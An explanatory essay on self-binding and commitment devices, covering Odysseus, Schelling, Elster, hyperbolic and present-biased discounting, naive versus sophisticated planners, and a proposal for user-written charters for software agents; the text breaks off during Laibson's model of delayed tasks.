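# Self-binding and precommitment: do planners need to predict themselves?

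## What is self-binding, and why would anyone restrict their own choices?

Self-binding, or precommitment, is the practice of restricting or penalising one's own later options in order to control one's later choice. The means of doing this, such as a lock, a fine or a friend with instructions, is called a commitment device. In his 1980 essay *The intimate contest for self-command*, the economist Thomas Schelling mentions people who put the alarm clock across the room so that they must get out of bed to turn it off. He also describes "Christmas saving" plans, whose customers commit themselves to weekly deposits until November and sometimes accept a lower interest rate because the bank makes their money harder to withdraw.

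Self-binding is puzzling on the usual account of rational choice. An extra option should do a person no harm, since she can ignore it, so nobody should give up anything to remove one. A saver who gives up interest to lock away her money apparently doubts that she would otherwise leave it alone. Much of the theory of self-binding is about what this doubt consists of and when it is justified.

### Odysseus and Circe

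The standard example comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. The Sirens sing to passing ships, and sailors who stop to listen never get home. Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin and in most of the later literature) wants to hear the song and survive it. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to add more rope if he begs them to let him go. When he begs, two of the men tie him tighter, and the crew row on until the Sirens are out of earshot.

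In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus learns from the goddess Circe that he will need to be restrained, though writers on self-binding usually present him as a man who knew his own weakness. Before he sails, she describes the Sirens, tells him to use wax and rope, and explains what the crew must do if he pleads with them. Schelling opens his essay with her speech. The Dickinson College Commentaries describe her advice as an antidote that lets him feel the Sirens' power without being harmed by it. Her warning applies to everyone, since the Sirens enchant all mankind. Odysseus had never heard their song, so he could not have predicted his reaction from his own past. He trusted Circe, applied her warning to himself and repeated it to his crew. He did have a self-prediction, meaning a belief about what he would choose later, but he got it from her. A person can likewise bind herself because of a friend's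 warning, or because of what usually happens to people in her position, with little insight into her own mind.

The wax keeps the rowers from hearing the song, so they never feel the temptation. The rope lets Odysseus feel it but stops him from acting on it. It also makes him depend on his crew, who get one order before the Sirens and the opposite order during the song. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026), an essay adapted from a lecture on the politics of self-binding, starts from a question Pelc often asks his graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? Homer's crew can answer this fairly easily, because Odysseus had already told them to ignore the second order.

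### Binding oneself to influence other people

Schelling's first work on commitment, "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), concerned negotiators who gain by visibly giving up their room to concede. If the other side can see that a negotiator is unable to go lower, it has to concede instead. The restriction works by changing what the opponent believes, so a negotiator who restricts himself in secret gains nothing. Self-binding, by contrast, can work without anyone else knowing, because a smoker who has thrown away her cigarettes no longer has them at hand.

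The economists Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, draw the line in the same place. They define a taste for commitment as a strict preference for a smaller set of future options, held for reasons internal to the person. This excludes a general who burns the bridge behind her army so that the enemy will expect a fight to the death. She may well foresee that she would retreat if the bridge were standing, but retreat would then be sensible, and she burns the bridge for its effect on the enemy. The smoker, by contrast, is worried about a choice that she already regards as a mistake.

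### Six units now or ten a day later

Suppose a person can have 6 units of enjoyment now or 10 units a day later. Researchers call the first option smaller-sooner and the second larger-later. The example uses enjoyment instead of money because anyone who can borrow and lend at a market rate will compare sums of money at that rate, however impatient she is for the pleasures that money buys. Ericson and Laibson trace this distinction to the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey in 1928.

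People generally discount rewards, valuing them less the longer they have to wait. For much of the twentieth century economists assumed exponential discounting, in which each day of delay multiplies the value by the same factor. With a daily factor of 0.7, the larger-later reward is worth 10 × 0.7 = 7 today, against 6 for the smaller-sooner one, so the person waits. If she considers the same pair D days in advance, she compares 10 × 0.7^(D+1) with 6 × 0.7^D. The factor 0.7^D cancels, which leaves 7 against 6 at any distance. A more impatient person, with a factor of 0.5, would value the larger-later reward at 5 and take the 6, but she would have made the same choice a week earlier. Neither person's preference changes as the rewards get closer, so neither would benefit from a commitment device.

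Under hyperbolic discounting, by contrast, a person's ranking of the two rewards can change as they get closer. Value falls with delay as A/(1 + kD), where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k sets how steeply value falls. With k = 1 per day, the smaller-sooner reward is worth 6/6 = 1 five days ahead and the larger-later one is worth 10/7 = 1.43, so the person plans to wait. At the moment of choice, the smaller reward is worth its full 6 and the larger one 10/2 = 5, so she takes the 6. This change of ranking is called a preference reversal. If D is the delay until the smaller reward, the two values are equal when 6/(1 + D) = 10/(2 + D), which gives D = 0.5. Half a day before the smaller reward arrives, both are worth 4, and from then on the smaller one is worth more.

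The reversal comes from the discount rate, the proportion of a reward's value lost with each further day of delay. Under the exponential curve, the rate is 30 per cent for every day. Under the hyperbolic curve, it is a half for the first day but only a seventh for the sixth. When both rewards are far off, the extra day takes away little of the larger reward's value, so the 4 additional units are worth the wait. When the smaller reward is available immediately, the extra day is the first day of delay, which takes away so much value that the 4 additional units no longer make up for it.

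Economists mostly use a simpler version that keeps the large discount on the first delay but replaces the rest of the curve with exponential discounting. Total value is what the person enjoys now plus β times everything later, with later items also discounted exponentially by a factor δ. Present bias is the case where β is below 1. Ericson and Laibson report that estimates typically put β well below 1 and δ close to 1. With β = 0.55 and δ = 1, the smaller-sooner reward is worth 6 at the moment of choice and the larger-later reward is worth 5.5. In advance, β shrinks both, so the smaller-sooner reward is worth 3.3 and the larger-later reward is still worth 5.5. Each cell of the table gives the value of the smaller-sooner reward first.

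| Time until the smaller reward | Exponential, factor 0.7 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Present bias, β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | 1.01 against 1.18 | 1 against 1.43 | 3.3 against 5.5 |
| One day | 4.2 against 4.9 | 3 against 3.33 | 3.3 against 5.5 |
| None | 6 against 7 | 6 against 5 | 6 against 5.5 |

The same arithmetic applies to chores. Ericson and Laibson's example is exercise, which takes effort now and improves health later. Suppose the effort is worth −6 and the benefit, a day later, is worth 10. Today's session is worth −6 + 0.55 × 10 = −0.5, so the present-biased person skips it. Next week's session is worth 0.55 × (10 − 6) = 2.2, so she is glad to sign up for it. When next week comes, the effort is immediate again and she skips that session too.

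Discount rates that fall with distance do not always call for a remedy, though. A promised reward may vanish before it arrives, if whoever promised it goes bankrupt, for instance. For someone who does not know how high that risk is, each day the promise survives is evidence that the risk is low, so she will sensibly discount distant delays at a lower rate than near ones. Ericson and Laibson point out that such a person can look like a hyperbolic discounter without having a self-control problem, and that she always prefers more choice to less.

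A person may also bind herself without expecting it to change her choice. In what economists call temptation models, an option can make her worse off just by being available, because resisting it is unpleasant. She might be sure that she will hold out for the 10 units and still pay to have the 6 removed, to spare herself the effort. Under present bias nobody would pay for that, because a restriction is worth something only if it changes what the person does. So buying a commitment device does not by itself prove that the buyer expects to give in, since she may only want to avoid the effort of resisting.

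### Wanting, expecting and doing

A preference reversal makes self-binding useful, but whether a person binds herself depends on what she believes about her later choices. The literature distinguishes her true β from the β she believes she will have later, usually written β̂.

A sophisticated person has β̂ = β. If both are 0.55, she correctly predicts that she will compare 5.5 with 6 and take the 6. The economist Robert Strotz, who first modelled the problem in the 1950s, asked what such a person can do about it. A naive person has β̂ = 1. She is just as biased, but she believes that next week she will see the choice as she does today, so she expects to wait and sees no point in a commitment device.

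A partially naive person knows that she is biased but underestimates by how much. In the running example, she foresees a lapse only if she believes her β will be below 0.6, because 10 × 0.6 = 6. If she believes it will be 0.8, she expects to compare 8 with 6 and wait, so she goes without a device, just as the naive person does. If she believes it will be 0.58, she foresees a narrow lapse, 5.8 against 6, and thinks that a fine of 0.3 on the smaller reward will be enough to stop her. When the day comes, the smaller reward is worth 5.7 to her after the fine and the larger one only 5.5. She takes the smaller reward and pays the fine, which leaves her worse off than the naive person, who takes the same reward without a fine.

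Discussions of self-control often confuse what a person wants to do later, what she expects to do, and what she does. Five days ahead, the sophisticated and the naive person with β = 0.55 both want to wait for the 10 units. Left alone, both lapse and take the 6, where a lapse is a choice that departs from a plan the person endorsed earlier. They differ only in what they expect. The naive person wrongly expects to wait, while the sophisticated person correctly expects to take the 6. In the present-bias model, people bind themselves because they expect to act differently from how they want to act. A gap between wanting and doing is not enough, because the naive person has that gap too and does not bind herself.

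The distinction also matters when researchers collect evidence. To find out whether someone's preferences are consistent, Ericson and Laibson suggest asking her now what she would like to choose at a later date, on the understanding that her answer does not bind her. Her answer shows what she wants to choose, but she may say "the 10 units" while fully aware that she will take the 6. To learn that, a researcher also has to ask what she thinks she will do.

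### Elster: rationality by indirect means

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave self-binding its first extended philosophical treatment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He described Ulysses as imperfectly rational. A fully rational man could simply listen to the Sirens and sail on. Ulysses can't, but he keeps his impulses from controlling him by having himself tied to the mast, and so achieves the same result. Elster treated self-binding as the main technique of imperfect rationality.

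He offered no one-line definition, only five conditions that a definition should respect. Rothwell (2017), in *The Constitution of Theseus*, a thesis in legal philosophy, explains several of them through a smoker who wants to stop:

- The person acts now in order to make a certain later choice more likely. A smoker who tells his friends that he is quitting, knowing that they will mock him if he fails, meets the condition. One who happens to leave his lighter at home does not.
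- If the act changes the later options, the new set must not contain all the old ones. Laying down wine to drink in ten years is no self-binding, because the owner can open it tonight.
- The act sets some causal process going in the outside world. Gritting one's teeth does not count.
- Binding oneself must be easier than the later choice would have been without it. A smoker who has to build up iron discipline first has gained nothing.
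- The person must do something, as opposed to merely staying in a state that she never chose to enter.

Rothwell takes the second condition to mean that the unwanted option has to disappear. That is hard to reconcile with the smoker who tells his friends, since he can still smoke and will only face ridicule. Elster's later work supports the looser reading. The chapter *Ulysses Revisited*, in his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which shares its title with Pelc's essay, lists several ways to bind oneself, including removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying access to them, and keeping oneself ignorant that they exist.

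The third condition is more contentious. It rules out purely mental effort, but the psychologist George Ainslie argues in *A Selectionist View of the Ego* that the will is itself a kind of bargaining situation. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend has not set a causal mechanism going, because everything depends on what the friend decides at midnight. *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on constitutional precommitment, answers that losing control at midnight is exactly what the drinker wanted. That seems right as far as it goes, and Odysseus's rowers are in the friend's position. Still, unlike a time lock, the people in such an arrangement can reconsider.

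Elster's 2000 book also separates the reasons for binding from the devices used to do it. The reasons he names are passion, change of preference and two kinds of time-inconsistency. The running example illustrates only time-inconsistency. Odysseus is a case of passion. The song comes closer, as the 6 units do, but it also deprives him of his judgement, which a discount curve describes poorly. Anger can be both a reason and a device. Elster observes that people bind themselves against anger and also commit themselves to it to get their way.

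Elster changed his mind about whether a people binds itself through politics. Many writers had described constitutions as a people's way of restraining itself, in a calm moment, against its own later folly. In the chapter on constitutions as constraints in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster finds this analogy already in Spinoza, who wrote that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods yet gave them no power to repeal established laws. Elster had himself suggested in 1979 that regular elections might protect an electorate from its own impulsiveness. The historian Jens Arup Seip, his friend and mentor, replied: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the 2000 book, Elster calls this remark too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and adds that Ulysses also put wax in other men's ears.

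Elster's reasons, as Rothwell reports them, go beyond the motives of politicians. A constitution's founders restrict people who had no part in writing it. A person deciding whether to smoke has a part of herself that plans ahead and can claim to be in charge, but no group in a society has a natural claim to speak for the whole. Society, he writes, has "neither an ego nor an id". Citizens can also always act outside the constitution, so it lacks the external mechanism that he required for self-binding in 1979. He did allow that an assembly voting unanimously to limit its own powers literally binds itself, and that a later generation with the same reasons for wanting the limits might loosely count as having bound itself.

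## How did Schelling treat self-control as a contest between selves?

Elster came to doubt that a society can bind itself as a person does, because no group in it can claim to speak for the whole. Schelling had a similar doubt about individual people. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) suggested that some people, for some decisions, are more like a small group than like the single-minded consumer of economics textbooks. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, Schelling (1978) had already written that a smoker who is trying to stop "behaves like two people", one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco. The one who wants to quit is in command most of the time, but the other needs only occasional control to spoil the plan.

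*The intimate contest for self-command* gives an example from Schelling's childhood. After seeing a film in which the young Admiral Byrd, the Antarctic explorer, went outdoors in shirtsleeves to toughen himself, Schelling resolved to sleep with one blanket too few. The boy who decided this at bedtime was warm. In the night a cold boy woke, too cold to fetch the blanket, cursed the boy who had removed it and resolved to put it back the next day. The cold boy always lost, because at the next bedtime the warm boy was in command again and made the same choice.

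In his 1982 lecture, Schelling compares two hotel guests, and the comparison shows that a change of preference need not be a contest between selves. A guest who knows that he will want to watch the late film usually makes sure that the room has a television. Another guest, who predicts the same wish, asks for a room without one and would even pay extra for it. He does not accept his later wish as a reason to satisfy it.

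### The tactics

Schelling took his self-control tactics from his earlier work on bargaining. Fontaine (2024) recounts in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* that Schelling's 1956 essay imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will not go higher. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away, and he can prove this to the seller. Schelling (1984) offers a smoker nearly the same arrangement in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*. She owes $100 to a political candidate she despises for any cigarette she smokes without 24 hours' notice.

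The most direct tactic is to remove the option, such as by keeping no liquor in the house or throwing the car keys into the darkness, where nobody can find them before morning. The later self wants the thing just as much but cannot get it. This works only until he can replace what is missing. Schelling describes a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal and is out three hours later looking for an open shop. A device also has to work in the time between temptation and act, which Schelling says is seconds for scratching and can be hours for a drink.

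A person can give someone else the authority to refuse his later self. Unlike a lock, a friend who holds the car keys can tell an emergency from a craving, but the later self can plead with the friend, as Odysseus did with his crew.

A large enough penalty leaves the tempting option available but makes it worse than waiting. In the running example, the person with β = 0.55 values the immediate reward at 6 units and the later one at 5.5, so any immediate penalty above 0.5 makes her wait. The penalty can also be shame, as for Elster's smoker who tells his friends that he is quitting. Schelling also found that people can sometimes penalize themselves. A man tells himself that if he sleeps late he will miss the baseball on television, and the threat gets him out of bed. This puzzled Schelling, since a man too weak to get up must believe he will later be strong enough to leave the television off.

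Delay gives the self who wants to quit a chance to return. Schelling imagines a device that hurts him whenever it detects nicotine in his blood, and that he can switch off only with three hours' notice. Desperate for a cigarette, he gives notice. If his resolve returns at any moment in the next three hours, he can reset the timer. Some people follow the same scheme on their honour, without a machine, and he reports that they rarely give notice and almost always withdraw it when they do. Delay also makes the smaller reward less tempting through discounting. Under the hyperbolic curve of the running example, the 6 units are worth only 6/1.2 = 5 if the person has to wait 0.2 days for them, the same as the 10 units a day away. A compulsory wait of more than about five hours therefore makes the person prefer the larger reward again.

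Some temptations are easier to avoid by acting a step earlier. Smokers trying to quit sometimes find that giving up alcohol helps at first, because a few glasses of wine make it easy to justify a cigarette after dinner. They refuse the wine while they still can, to avoid facing a cigarette they could not resist.

Bright-line rules defend against what bargaining theorists call salami tactics, in which one side takes what it wants in steps too small to be worth a fight. A limit of zero cigarettes leaves no room for small exceptions. Schelling once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal. The rule worked well, but it led to "tortured reasoning" on Thanksgiving afternoon and on westward flights across the Atlantic, where the afternoon hardly ends, and to token sandwiches that counted as the evening meal on the drive home from skiing. A clear rule also ends deliberation. Doctors report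 that patients flatly ordered to stop smoking quit more reliably, and more comfortably, than patients given any choice. Ainslie's theory of willpower addresses why anyone would obey a rule that nobody enforces.

### Where the likeness to bargaining fails

All of these tactics settle a later decision in advance or change the incentives for it, as threats and promises do between rivals. Unlike rivals, however, the selves can hardly negotiate, because they are never present together. In ordinary planning, Schelling writes, a person behaves as if a "superself" were dealing evenhandedly with each momentary self, but the contest has no superself. A footnote to the lecture imagines each self hiring an attorney, so that the attorneys could meet and strike a deal that their clients could not.

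Rivals can also bluff, which is nearly impossible against oneself because both selves have the same memory. A smoker can hide his cigarettes but can hardly forget where he put them. His doctor could lie that the next one will kill him, but he cannot ask the doctor to lie and then believe it. Punishment works badly too, because if a threat fails to deter, the person who made it suffers the penalty. Schelling concludes that "one can only regret the whole attempt".

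The later self cannot retaliate against the earlier one. A house seller who feels cheated can refuse to deal with the buyer again, but a smoker at midnight can do nothing to the self who threw the cigarettes away that morning. Elster added that the self who wants to stop drinking typically plans ahead, while the self who wants to drink attends only to the present episode. The economist Cowen (1991) disagreed in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, arguing that because the two selves recur, the impulsive one can prepare for the next conflict. It can accept work that keeps a person on call at weekends, which makes an alcohol-free camping trip hard to arrange. It can smoke stronger cigarettes after a meal in the non-smoking section. It can even bind the cautious self. In a wartime study of radio appeals by the sociologist Robert Merton, some listeners telephoned at once to pledge money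 for war bonds so that they would be committed before they had second thoughts.

The war-bond listeners are Cowen's best evidence because they described their own motive. Smoking harder after a restaurant meal may just be craving. Cowen offers these cases as anecdotes to support an argument and doesn't claim to have surveyed the psychology. They show one self acting against its rival's future turns. In a single choice, such as the one between 6 units and 10, no further turn follows, so the later self still cannot retaliate.

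Even a later self that only lives for the moment can look for a way round a device, and it knows everything the earlier self knew when setting it up. The smoker's bet therefore has to withstand a determined attempt to escape it by the person who made it, whereas the buyer's bet has to convince a seller. Schelling notes that a bet with a real friend stakes respect more than money, and that if the other party is no friend and the sum is large, the loser probably need not pay. Handing the money to a third party beforehand helps. A vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast is weaker still, because nobody else has an interest in enforcing it, as a lender has in collecting a debt. But tight enforcement can backfire, since a person who arranged never to drive again may face an emergency in which she has to.

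### The planner and the doers

Shefrin and Thaler's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (working paper 1978, final version 1981) supplies the superself that Schelling found missing. It models a person as one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. The doer of period t decides how much to consume, cₜ, and cares only about the satisfaction it brings, Zₜ(cₜ). The planner cares about all periods and wants to maximize V(Z₁, …, Z_T) within lifetime income, but she does none of the spending. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend it, leaving nothing for the others.

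A doer is more short-sighted than anyone in the earlier examples. The person with β = 0.55 values tomorrow's 10 units at 5.5, so a small fine stops her from taking 6 today. Today's doer values those 10 units at nothing, so only a fine of more than 6 would stop him.

The planner can control the doers in two ways. She can limit their choices with rules, such as an annuity that pays a fixed sum each year or a ban on borrowing. Or she can leave the choice to them and change how it feels, for instance through guilt. Guilt makes whatever the doer still consumes less enjoyable, which is a loss for the planner too. Rules avoid that loss, but they often need outside help and work badly when there is a legitimate reason for an exception.

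Shefrin and Thaler illustrate the trade-off with a bank. An owner who handles loan applications himself uses a credit-scoring program and also interviews the applicants, because the interviews improve his decisions by more than they cost. Then he hires a loan officer who is just as skilled but does not keep the profits and may be careless or dishonest. The owner may now do better to drop the interviews and rely on the program. He would adopt this rule only because the officer's interests differ from his own.

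If people resemble firms in this respect, they should use the same controls, and Shefrin and Thaler collect cases where they do. Some college basketball players with professional contracts asked for a $10,000 bonus payable on graduation, which brings forward part of the reward for finishing their degrees. Many students turned down subsidised loans at 3 per cent, apparently because they followed a rule against borrowing, even though they could have put the money in a savings account at a profit. These cases fit the model but don't test it against other explanations, since a student who dislikes being in debt would also refuse the loan.

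Because the planner and the doer exist at the same time, the model can describe a person who feels torn while she is choosing. Schelling's selves alternate, so they fit the boy with the blanket better than they fit a dieter who watches herself reach for the cake.

### What the planner has to know

Schelling builds self-prediction into his definition of the problem, in which a person would decide one way now and "knows" that he will decide another way later. Knowing this does not settle what he should do. Shefrin and Thaler describe a man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time. When he shops at three, he can predict his dinner preference perfectly, but that gives him no reason to buy the fish. A man who knows that hunger and kitchen smells make him order too much in restaurants does have a reason to phone in his order early, because he regards the later choice as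 a mistake. The planner therefore needs to judge which preference is better as well as predict the later one. Schelling was wary of always siding with the planner, since the warm boy was brave about a cold that he could not feel.

The amount she has to predict also varies with the tactic. A fine must outweigh the temptation, so she needs some idea of how strong it will be. A delay requires knowing roughly how long the craving lasts, and a bright-line rule requires knowing which excuses she will find convincing. Removing the option requires much less prediction. Schelling recommends mittens for a person with hives who scratches in his sleep. The patient needs to know only that he is likely to scratch, and Schelling adds that his doctor will think of mittens if he does not.

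Prediction can also undermine self-control. According to Schelling, people may be able to stop only if they believe they can, which he calls a central dilemma of self-management. He thinks a self-help book with "maybe" in its title would invite failure. A smoker who expects to lapse has good reason to bind herself, but the same expectation may make the lapse more likely.

### Software agents in the contest

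Schelling's self-control devices were mostly locks, clocks and friends. In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, an August 2026 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Schrage argues that software agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, now affect which self wins. Schrage worries that a perfectly obedient agent will serve whichever self is giving it instructions, whereas economists who study delegation usually worry that an agent will pursue its own interests. In his example, a chief financial officer instructs an agent to flag any vendor renewal over 5 per cent before accepting it, then tells it at 11 p.m. to push one through anyway. If the agent complies, the officer's tired self has overruled the rested one without noticing.

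Schrage proposes that users write a charter for their agents in a reflective moment. Under the charter, the agent responds to the 11 p.m. instruction by logging the conflict and showing it to the officer, rather than obeying or refusing. For weightier decisions he adds "Reflective Escrow": the agent finishes the work but withholds the result until the user submits a revised instruction. The revision must change an assumption, a criterion of success, a constraint or a trade-off, not just the wording. The charter has authority because its author wrote it deliberately, away from temptation, and accepted that later results would count for or against it. Schrage does not claim that the officer's daytime self is the true one. The officer does not have to predict how he will behave at 11 p.m., because the agent only compares the new instruction with the old one.

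In Schelling's terms, this combines surveillance with a hurdle, which slows the late-night self down without binding it. It is open to the usual counter-moves, since a tired officer can invent a new assumption about as easily as Schelling could eat a token sandwich. Schrage's model charter also expressly allows its author to reverse past decisions, because Schrage wants people to learn and change their minds.

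Schrage reports no trial of the scheme and acknowledges borrowing the vocabulary of game theory without doing its mathematics. His main empirical claim is a forecast that, over the next decade, people who use agents to avoid deliberating will diverge measurably from people who record and question their own overrides. One of his measures is how often a user accepts the agent's recommendation unchanged, which is about 94 per cent for an officer who revises one in seventeen. He concedes that this figure cannot show whether an expert rightly trusts a good tool or has stopped paying attention.

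## When does someone who foresees a lapse choose to bind?

Schelling collected many ways of binding oneself but did not work out when any of them is worth using. The economic theory of that question goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz imagined a man who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over the rest of his life and draws up the plan that looks best to him today. He concluded that the man, if free to reconsider, generally would not keep to the plan, even if his tastes and means turned out exactly as he had expected.

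The trouble comes from discounting a pleasure by how far away it is. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne next 26 September. The man may care about it because that day is his birthday, which is a fixed date. He may also care less about it because it is months away, and that delay shrinks every day. His plans hold only if he discounts exponentially, as with the daily factor of 0.7 in the running example. Strotz called this the harmony case.

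### Ignoring the problem, binding, or planning around it

Someone outside the harmony case may not realize it. He makes a plan, drops it for one that gives more to the present, and expects the new plan to last. Strotz called him a spendthrift, and later writers call him naive.

Someone who foresees a lapse can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his later self. Strotz had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought joining the army was perhaps the supreme commitment device open to most people, unless it was marrying in order to settle down. He expected recruits to regret enlisting at some point, because someone who would never want to leave has no reason to bind himself. The US Army gave volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which Strotz took as a way to attract men who wanted the army's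 paternalism but not right away.

If no device is available, the man can use what Strotz called consistent planning, which means choosing the best of the plans he would carry out. In the running example, the person with β = 0.55 will not wait for the 10 units, so her best plan is to take the 6. Her forecast can also change what she does earlier. Suppose that on the previous day someone offers her 4 units on the spot if she gives up both the 6 and the 10. She knows that if she refuses, she will take the 6 the next day, which is worth 0.55 × 6 = 3.3 to her now, so she accepts the 4. A naive person with the same β expects to wait for the 10, which is worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 now, so she refuses the 4 and then takes the 6 the next day. Without a device, the accurate forecast leaves the first person with 2 fewer units than the naive one. With a device that locked away the 6, she would wait for the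 10 and end up with more than either of them gets without one. She would give up as much as 1.5 units on the spot for such a device.

Consistent planning requires more self-prediction than precommitment does. To want to bind herself, a planner only has to believe that she would otherwise depart from her plan. She can't plan consistently unless she knows what she would do in every situation she might put herself in. In the harmony case, a person needs no such forecast. She can work out the best plan from her preferences and assume she will follow it, because she will compare the options the same way later. The spendthrift wrongly makes the same assumption.

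Strotz also described how people could come to stick to their plans without predicting their later choices. He supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. If this training changes a person's tastes, precommitment never attracts him, but if it changes only his habits, he still occasionally splurges or binges. Strotz supported this supposition mainly with second-hand generalisations about how poorer Americans spent their money.

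### A penalty that is too weak

The table compares three people who all have a true β of 0.55 and differ only in the β they expect to have. One is the partially naive person from the earlier example, who expects a β of 0.58 and chooses too small a fine. The figures 0.55 and 0.84 come from *Who Chooses Commitment?*, a study of gym attendance. Each comparison gives the larger-later reward first.

| Believed β | What she expects | What she arranges | What happens |
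|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5.5 against 6, a lapse | A fine of 0.6 | 5.5 against 5.4, so she waits |
| 0.58 | 5.8 against 6, a narrow lapse | A fine of 0.3, which should leave 5.8 against 5.7 | 5.5 against 5.7, so she takes the 6 and pays |
| 0.84 | 8.4 against 6, no lapse | Nothing | 5.5 against 6, so she takes the 6 |

If the later reward were 7 units instead of 10, the person who believes her weight on later rewards is 0.84 would expect to value it at 0.84 × 7 = 5.88. That is less than the 6 she would get by lapsing, so she would foresee a lapse. She would think a fine of 0.2 was enough to prevent it, but she would actually value the later reward at only 3.85, so the fine would have to exceed 2.15.

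A fine as small as 0.3 makes sense when she thinks she may have a good reason to take the 6 after all. The later reward might turn out to be worth only 2, for instance, and she would then want to take the 6 and pay the fine. If she were certain that a fine would stop her, a fine of 100 would cost her no more than one of 0.3, since she would expect never to pay either. Because she is not certain, she looks for the smallest fine that will work, and an error of 0.03 in her forecast is enough to make it fail. A savings experiment by the economist Anett John suggests that real savers also misjudge the fine they need.

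Fines in money also lose force because, as O'Donoghue and Rabin point out in *Present Bias* (2015), money paid today mostly reduces what a person consumes later. At the moment of temptation, she therefore discounts the fine by β, as she does everything in the future. To close the gap of 0.5 between 6 and 5.5, the fine would have to be above 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. The person who believes her β is 0.58 would think 0.35 was enough. Embarrassment in front of a friend would only have to be above 0.5, because she feels it immediately.

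### When foresight does the work of a device

Present bias leads people to delay chores, such as the exercise session in the earlier example, and foresight affects chores and pleasures differently. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) compares the two using a single cinema programme. On four successive Saturdays, the cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to a viewer whose β is one half.

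In the version with a chore, a person has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. Someone with no present bias writes it on the first Saturday and misses the film worth 3. The naive person compares missing 3 today with missing 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, and puts the report off. She puts it off again on the second Saturday (5 against 4) and the third (8 against 6.5), so she misses the best film. The sophisticated person reasons backwards. She sees that she would put the report off on the third Saturday, so putting it off on the second would mean missing the last film. That loss counts as 6.5 against 5, so she will write the report on the second Saturday. Knowing this, she puts it off on the first Saturday and watches the film.

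On that first Saturday she would pay nothing for a commitment device. She foresees that she would lapse in the third week, so she already expects to write the report in the second, which is the date she now prefers.

In the version with a treat, she has a voucher for one film. Someone with no present bias waits for the film worth 13. The naive person waits two weeks and then takes the film worth 8, because by then the last film counts as only 6.5 to her. The sophisticated person foresees that she would take the 8 on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday that prospect would be worth only 4 to her, so she would take the 5 instead. On the first Saturday the 5 is worth only 2.5, so she uses her voucher on the film worth 3. She gives in early for the same reason as the person who accepted 4 units the day before. On the first Saturday, a binding promise to wait for the last film would be worth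 6.5 to her instead of 3.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this contrast. A slight present bias can severely harm only naive people when the task is a chore, and only sophisticated people when it is a treat. Foresight can also make a person overcorrect by acting too early. In another of their examples, a student has to write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday, and it will be better if she has a whole day for it. Without present bias, she would write it on Saturday. A sophisticated student with present bias knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday and miss the football she most wants to see, so she writes a worse paper on Friday.

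Most people probably fall somewhere between naive and sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) show in *Choice and Procrastination* that anyone who underestimates her bias, however slightly, will procrastinate severely in some situation. In their model, she chooses which task to do as well as when. She plans to do the task with the greatest long-run benefit, but she decides whether to do it today by comparing today's effort with the small loss from a short delay. An extra option can therefore make procrastination worse. An employee might join her company's pension plan at once if it had a single investment, but if it had a dozen, she might keep meaning to work out which is best and never join. For the same reason, people may put off an important goal for longer than a trivial one.

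She never sees a need for a device, because every day she expects to act soon. The model assumes that she is certain of her mistaken forecast and never fully learns from experience. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that people sometimes do notice their own optimism, which would matter for binding. Suppose the person who believes her β is 0.84 allows a one in ten chance that it will turn out to be below 0.6. Five days ahead, having the 6 removed would gain her 5.5 − 3.3 = 2.2 if she lapses and nothing if she doesn't, so removal is worth 0.22 to her. She can therefore want a device without predicting a lapse, as long as she thinks a lapse is possible and the device's drawbacks are worth less than 0.22 to her.

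### Why a correct forecast may not be enough

Strotz thought that people precommitted surprisingly little, given how often their plans fail. He blamed uncertainty, since people who do not know their future tastes and opportunities will also give something up to keep their options open. The two motives compete in the running example if there is a chance p that the 10 units will turn out to be worth only 2. The sophisticated person who leaves her options open will take the 6 in any case, which is worth 3.3 to her five days ahead. If she has the 6 removed, she gets 5.5 if the 10 units keep their value and 1.1 if they don't, so removal is better as long as p is below a half. If she must also give up 1 unit when she sets up the device, p has to be below about 0.27. The person who believes 0.84 has no reason to remove the 6 at any p above zero, because she expects to wait when waiting is worthwhile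 and to take the 6 when it isn't.

Laibson (2015) puts dollar figures on this conflict in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* In his model, a person has one task to do, which takes an hour. The effort it takes varies with how busy she is, and she learns each day's effort cost only when the day begins. Laibson sets the average cost at $20, a typical hourly wage, and in his main illustration it ranges from nothing to $40. Each day of delay loses her $5, or $1,825 over a year, which is roughly what a household earning about $61,000 gives up by not joining a pension plan with employer contributions. Her β is 0.7, and she knows it.

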